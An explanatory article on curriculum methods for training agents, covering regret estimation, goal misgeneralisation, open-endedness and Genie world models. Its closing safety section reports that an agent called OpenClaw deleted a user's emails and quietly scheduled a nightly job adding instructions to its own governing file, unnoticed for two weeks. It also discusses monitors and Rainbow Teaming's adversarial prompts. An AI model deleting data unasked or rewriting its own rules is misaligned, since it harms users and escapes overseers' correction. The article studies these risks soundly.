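Cho and colleagues tried to fix the regret estimate by adding a second kind of error. Their method trains a model to predict what the student will observe next, and adds the model's prediction error to positive value loss. It also favours levels where training seems to help on other levels, judged by whether those levels' scores fall afterwards. On unfamiliar mazes, students trained this way for 10,000 updates did better than ACCEL's students after 20,000, and training took 14 hours instead of 27. However, prediction error is not the same as regret, because it could stay high in a level full of random events even if the student had nothing left to learn there.

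In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) looked at why the usual scores miss hard levels. Positive value loss is high when the student does better than expected, but on a hard level the student is more likely to do worse. MaxMC is high only if the student makes at least one very good attempt, which is also unlikely. Their own score, Maximised Negative Advantage, is high when the student reaches a promising position and then wastes it.

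The reasoning starts from a simple bound. If a level has no randomness and the student's value estimates $V$ are accurate, then at any step $t$ the reward so far plus the estimated rest is a return that some policy could achieve. So the best such total during an attempt gives a lower limit on regret:

$$\text{Regret} \geq \max_t\left(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right) - V(s_0)$$

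Suppose a student expects a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze. It finds a key, and its estimate rises to 0.7, but then it misses the door. The bound gives a regret of at least 0.5 (ignoring the discount), even though the attempt earned nothing. The actual score averages similar comparisons over the whole attempt. Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level, because overoptimistic estimates could make an unsolvable level look valuable. The score therefore misses solvable levels that the student has never solved.

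DEGen is a newer method that returns to PAIRED's idea of a trained teacher. PAIRED's teacher builds the whole level before the student starts, so it is hard to tell which of its choices mattered. DEGen's teacher builds only the parts that the student can see as it explores, and gets separate feedback on each part. The main test used mazes with a locked door. Mazes that require the key are hard, and they are also rare, because the student can walk around the door in most random mazes.

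With 13×13 training mazes of this type, DEGen did best on the test mazes. PLR came second when it used the new score but did very badly with either of the old ones. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly. As the training mazes grew to 17×17 and 21×21, DEGen's lead over PLR and ACCEL increased, even though both also used the new score. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train, and the researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of updates, not equal training time. In the ordinary small mazes without keys, DEGen only matched the replay methods.

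### Regret that training cannot remove

Even when regret is measured perfectly, training can't always reduce it, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. For example, two T-shaped mazes might look identical to the student but have the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong side gives −1. The student can do no better than guess, for an average return of 0. A policy given the goal's location would get 1, so the student's regret is 1 however long it trains.

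If we add ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, their regret can never exceed 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore eventually choose only the T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn. The student can then have a minimax regret policy and still be unable to solve ordinary mazes. The learnability score has a similar weakness, because the student succeeds in half of its attempts on the T-mazes, which gives those mazes the highest possible score of 0.25.

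Beukman and colleagues proposed solving the problem in rounds. After the first round, the student's behaviour stays fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the teacher chose. The teacher then picks from the remaining levels, and the student learns what to do in new situations. At equilibrium, each round keeps the original worst-case guarantee, and the largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise.

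They tested this with a game in which the student has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. Sometimes it can see the answer and sometimes it has to guess, with ten times as much at stake when it guesses. Robust PLR trained the student almost entirely on guessing, so it did badly even when the answer was visible. With the new method, the student guessed as well as possible and was always right when it could see the answer.

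The researchers designed these experiments to produce regret that training cannot remove, and gave the teacher exact regret values. They acknowledge that such regret has rarely been a problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that inaccurate regret estimates partly hide the problem, so it could become more serious as the estimates improve.

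### The mouse and the cheese

Regret may also help with a safety problem called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn either to look for cheese or to run to the corner. These behaviours differ only when the cheese is somewhere else.

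Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, as domain randomisation does. Training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy within a small margin of the best average. If the levels where the two goals require different behaviour are no more common than that margin, training may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. For example, suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could produce that mouse. The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often it will.

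The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the student's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its average return on any mix of the allowed levels is within the same margin of the best possible. The theorem assumes that the student can see the whole level, so one policy could be optimal on every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so a teacher that maximises regret will look for those mazes. If the student sees only part of the level, the guarantee has to allow for regret that the student cannot remove, as in the T-mazes.

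Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the corner maze, mice trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. Those trained with any of the tested versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL pursued the right goal even at 1%.

The results were less clear in the other two environments. When the false goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, domain randomisation also worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. In the third environment, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce during training, so the mouse can learn to value collecting them for their own sake. Here ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best possible return from the student's past attempts. High returns were rare in the levels that distinguished the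 goals, so the estimates were too low and the teacher did not choose those levels often enough. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return, the student pursued the right goal in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

Very rare levels were a problem for the methods that had to estimate regret. Robust PLR cannot replay a level it has never drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that distinguished the goals. In a separate test with edits that could make this change, ACCEL prevented the problem even when the original training levels included no such levels.

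The approach also depends on the reward being reliable in these rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked. If those levels wrongly rewarded reaching the corner, a mouse that ran to the corner would have no regret, and the teacher would give extra training to any mouse that went for the cheese.

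## The argument that open-endedness leads to general intelligence

Every teacher described so far chooses from a space of levels that a person designed. ACCEL can go on editing mazes for ever, but it will never produce a road or a web page. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued that this limit holds back AI as a whole, and that getting past it is a promising route to general intelligence. Their argument has four steps:

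1. Training data now limits AI progress more than the design of models or training methods does.
2. Any fixed dataset or simulator eventually has nothing left to teach.
3. To keep improving, a system must therefore look for data beyond it.
4. If a system keeps doing this and retains what it learns, it becomes more and more general.

Jiang and colleagues accepted that current models may also lack other things, such as causal understanding, but argued that a model with all of these would still depend on what its data contained. A fixed dataset cannot include every fact, and it goes out of date. A simulator with adjustable settings offers many variations, but only on the tasks its designers had in mind. Research on UED, their own field, had used only simulators of this kind, which they considered unsuitable for training a general intelligence.

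Their running example is a virtual assistant that talks to people and uses websites for them. It could learn from its own experience after release, but that can go wrong. If the assistant finds good deals on Amazon, it visits Amazon more often, so more of its new data comes from there. Retraining makes it better at using Amazon, and eventually it stops trying other shops. In symbols, the assistant is stuck when its parameters $\theta^*$ satisfy

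$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\left[\mathcal{L}(Z, \theta)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)$ is the data that the assistant's own behaviour produces and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error. It already fits that data as well as it can, so retraining changes nothing, even if there are better deals elsewhere.

To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues proposed searching for the task $m$ with the highest total of three terms:

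$$m^* = \arg\max_{m}\left(C(m,\pi) + \alpha_D\sum_i \Delta_D(m, m_i) - \sum_k \alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m, m_k)\right)$$

Here $C$ is how much the current policy $\pi$ could learn from the task, which is what PLR and ACCEL try to estimate for levels. The next term rewards distance from tasks $m_i$ that the search has already found. The last one subtracts distance from examples $m_k$ of real tasks that people care about, which Jiang and colleagues call *grounding*. With all the weights $\alpha$ set to 1 and invented numbers, three tasks might compare like this:

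| Task | Learning potential | Distance from earlier tasks | Distance from real tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another maze | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A puzzle with random rules | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A train-booking website | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A teacher that selected only for learning potential would choose a different maze. The formula is a goal for future teachers, since Jiang and colleagues had no specific method for searching the huge space or setting the weights. They also saw a risk in too much grounding, because a task that looks useless may teach a skill the agent needs later.

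### Testing the "if and only if"

Jiang and colleagues concluded that "increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if facilitated by open-ended exploration". How strong this claim is depends on their definitions. They call model A more general than model B on a set of tasks if A reaches a passing standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. They define an *increasingly general intelligence* as a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense, and then equate general intelligence with such a system.

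This makes the "only if" half true almost by definition. A system that never gets new data will presumably stop improving, and a system that stops improving does not count as generally intelligent. Suppose a model learned from one dataset to do every job that people do today, and then never learned anything again. Most people would call it generally intelligent, but under this definition it is not. So the argument gives a good reason to think that endless improvement needs an endless supply of new data, but much less reason to think that human-level ability across many tasks does.

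Jiang and colleagues could reply that the model would soon be out of date. But in their framework, people can help find new data, so a lab that regularly collects examples of its model's mistakes and retrains on them is already doing a version of what they recommend. If that counts as exploration, the claim is easier to accept but less surprising.

The "if" half needs more assumptions. Jiang and colleagues stated one of them, that the agent retains its past solutions. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting), which the paper treats as a separate research problem.

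The new tasks also have to be relevant. Suppose a fixed model can do 1,000 office tasks, and an agent learns to solve one new maze every day. In less than three years the agent will be able to do more tasks than the model, but it will never be more general, because it still can't do the office work. This is a counterexample to their statement that an increasingly general intelligence will eventually overtake any agent that is not one. Later in the paper they concede that open-ended learning does not by itself imply general intelligence, since an agent that could do anything in Minecraft still couldn't be trusted to drive a car.

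Finally, the system needs a reliable way to judge success. This is easy in a maze, where the agent either reaches the goal or does not. For the virtual assistant, Jiang and colleagues suggested a substitute such as whether users engage with what it shows them, but an assistant can learn to attract clicks without being right or useful. The assumption that success can be judged reliably is probably the hardest to satisfy on real-world tasks, since the usual regret scores were unreliable even in simulated robot navigation.

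### A definition of open-endedness

Two years later, several of the researchers had moved to Google DeepMind and were trying to say precisely what "open-ended" means. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start with an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts. These could be research papers, strategies for a game or successive versions of an agent. After seeing the first $t$ artefacts, the observer predicts artefact $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

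$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, there is always a harder artefact to predict further ahead. Learnability means that seeing more artefacts always improves the observer's predictions of later ones. A simple error that passes both tests is $\ell(t,T) = T - t$:

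| Artefacts seen | Error on artefact 15 | Error on artefact 16 | Error on artefact 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty test because, once the observer knows what kind of noise it is, every future frame is equally hard to predict. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels may stay surprising, but it fails the learnability test because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

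However, a meaningless process can meet both conditions without any intelligence. Consider a running total that starts at zero, gains 1 each time a coin lands heads and loses 1 each time it lands tails. After $t$ tosses, the best prediction of the total after $T$ tosses is the current total, and the average squared error is $T - t$. This error grows as $T$ increases and shrinks as $t$ increases, so the total is open-ended for an observer who measures squared error. Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody would care about this total, since they let the observer choose the error measure and with it what counts as interesting. They also claim only that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, not that it is sufficient.

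### Does superhuman intelligence have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human could. People and societies build up knowledge and technology by continually inventing things. The researchers argue that a superhuman system would have to be able to do this too, so it would have to be open-ended.

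The difficulty is that the definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student may find the designs surprising and instructive, but a mouse cannot learn from them, and an alien with far more advanced knowledge may not find them surprising. The same applies to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Expert players learned from its unexpected moves, but an average player may be unable to follow them, and someone who already knew the perfect strategy would learn nothing.

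Hughes and colleagues reply that allowing different observers does not make the definition arbitrary. Once researchers fix the observer, they can measure open-endedness by testing how well that observer predicts the system. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computer program that could explain the data, but they leave that question open.

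This answers the charge of subjectivity well, but it leaves a gap in the main argument. A machine whose discoveries no human could understand would still be superhuman, but it would not be open-ended for human observers, as Hughes and colleagues recognise when they discuss safety. Their argument better supports the narrower claim that a superhuman system must be open-ended for people to keep learning from it.

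### From 25 billion tasks to generated worlds

DeepMind had already tried the London group's approach on a much larger scale. In 2023 it introduced AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world. Combining different landscapes and games gave 25 billion possible task variants. Like PLR, AdA's training curriculum prioritized the tasks from which the agent could learn most. Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel were among the researchers who worked on AdA.

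According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA gradually learned to handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, either immediately or after a few attempts, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They therefore call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of about one month, and say it would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times as much computing power. They expect POET to stop producing novelty too, once its agents can solve every terrain its settings allow.

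AdA's results support the claim that a fixed simulator eventually runs out of new things for an agent to learn, even if it has billions of tasks. But they suggest that tasks were only part of the problem, since a larger neural network also helped the agent generalise.

Genie, another DeepMind project, could provide a much richer supply of tasks. It is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a player will see after each action. It produces one image after another, and so acts as a simulator that nobody had to program. Dennis, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel co-wrote the first Genie paper, which appeared in February 2024. That December, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that Genie 2 could let future agents train in a limitless series of new worlds.

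Genie 2's worlds could last a minute at most, and often went wrong sooner, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and stayed consistent for several minutes. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Google opened it to some paying subscribers the next month (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

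These advances make the worlds better for training agents, but there is less evidence that agents have learned much in them. Google tested Genie 3 by giving its game-playing agent, SIMA, goals to reach in generated worlds, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. The Decoder reported that agents could take only a limited set of actions at that stage, and that worlds with several agents were unreliable.

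Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced the next agent, which came closer to the original idea. It learned from recordings of people playing commercial games, but can also operate in new Genie 3 worlds and improve by trial and error, Particle News reported. Google's language model Gemini sets the tasks and provides the feedback. This system has most of the parts of an open-ended teacher. A stronger test would be to let it create its own worlds for months and see whether the agent's abilities keep growing past the point where AdA's levelled off.

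Two of the problems with the 2022 argument would remain. Genie 3 simulates the results of an agent's actions without being given the agent's goal, so something else has to judge success, and a language model used as the judge can be wrong. A world model trained on a fixed collection of videos is also a fixed simulator. It may cover far more than a maze generator, but by Jiang and colleagues' reasoning it too would eventually need new data.

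### The forecast of a plateau

Hughes and colleagues predicted in 2024 that making models larger and training them on more passively collected data would soon stop producing improvements, and would not be enough for superhuman intelligence. They argued that a system learns to invent by trying ideas, seeing what happens and adjusting, a process that written records seldom show clearly. A dataset for learning this skill might exist in principle, they said, but collecting one in advance would be very inefficient.

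AI has improved enormously since then, but developers used reinforcement learning as well as passive data. Reinforcement learning was one of the routes that Hughes and colleagues had recommended, so the progress fits their view that experience matters. It doesn't show whether training on passive data alone would have reached a plateau, because the leading models combine both methods.

Recent results in mathematics are a better test of whether a system has to find its own problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts by one of its models. The model worked on problems that OpenAI gave it rather than choosing its own.

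The model made real discoveries, and mathematicians can learn from its proofs. This is a large advance on 2024, when Hughes and colleagues described foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI, as limited in their ability to discover new knowledge. The model's results also show that a system can discover a great deal without choosing its own questions. But any list of problems will run out, much as AdA's tasks did, unless somebody adds to it. Mathematicians can keep adding problems, so people and models together could form an open-ended system even if the model alone is not one.

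Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this, because a computer can check a proof written in the right form. Few other subjects have such a reliable test of success.

### Can people keep up?

A system that keeps producing surprises is difficult to supervise. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) had already asked whether people could control the creativity of such systems without losing its benefits. Hughes and colleagues worry that as discoveries become more complex, people may no longer understand them well enough to give useful guidance. They also worry that even people who do understand the discoveries may struggle to direct a system that has no fixed objective to correct. The system might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins, or discover something dangerous.

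Hughes and colleagues regard these as problems of usefulness as well as safety. A system that people can't understand is no longer open-ended for them, and Hughes and colleagues think nobody should try to build one. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, for example by designing systems that teach people about their discoveries.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that safety has to come before deployment. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and point out that novelty makes a single safety test inadequate, because later artefacts may be much harder to predict than those the testers saw.

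In the earlier example, where the error is $T - t$, an inspector who studies the first 10 artefacts and then leaves has an error of 90 on artefact 100, while one who studies each artefact before the next appears never has an error above 1 on the next. Much of the risk therefore depends on how far the system gets ahead of the people checking it. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each artefact can differ from the last, and using lightweight automatic monitors that pass suspicious cases to more capable ones.

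An unpredictable system is not necessarily harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment. Their real-world examples involve OpenClaw, a software agent they consider only a forerunner of open-ended AI. In one case, it deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. That was a serious failure, but an ordinary agent with a poor memory could make the same mistake. In a more relevant case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

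They also claim that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two must make the third worse. The need for human checking makes this plausible, but they do not prove it. Better monitoring tools could let people check artefacts faster without making the artefacts less novel.

Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that open-ended methods can make AI safer. For instance, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan, Jiang, Parker-Holder, Rocktäschel and others, used an evolutionary search to generate varied prompts that expose weaknesses in language models. Sheth and colleagues welcome such work, but reply that the same ability to adapt and discover can also produce failures that are harder to predict, so the systems doing the testing need safety checks too.
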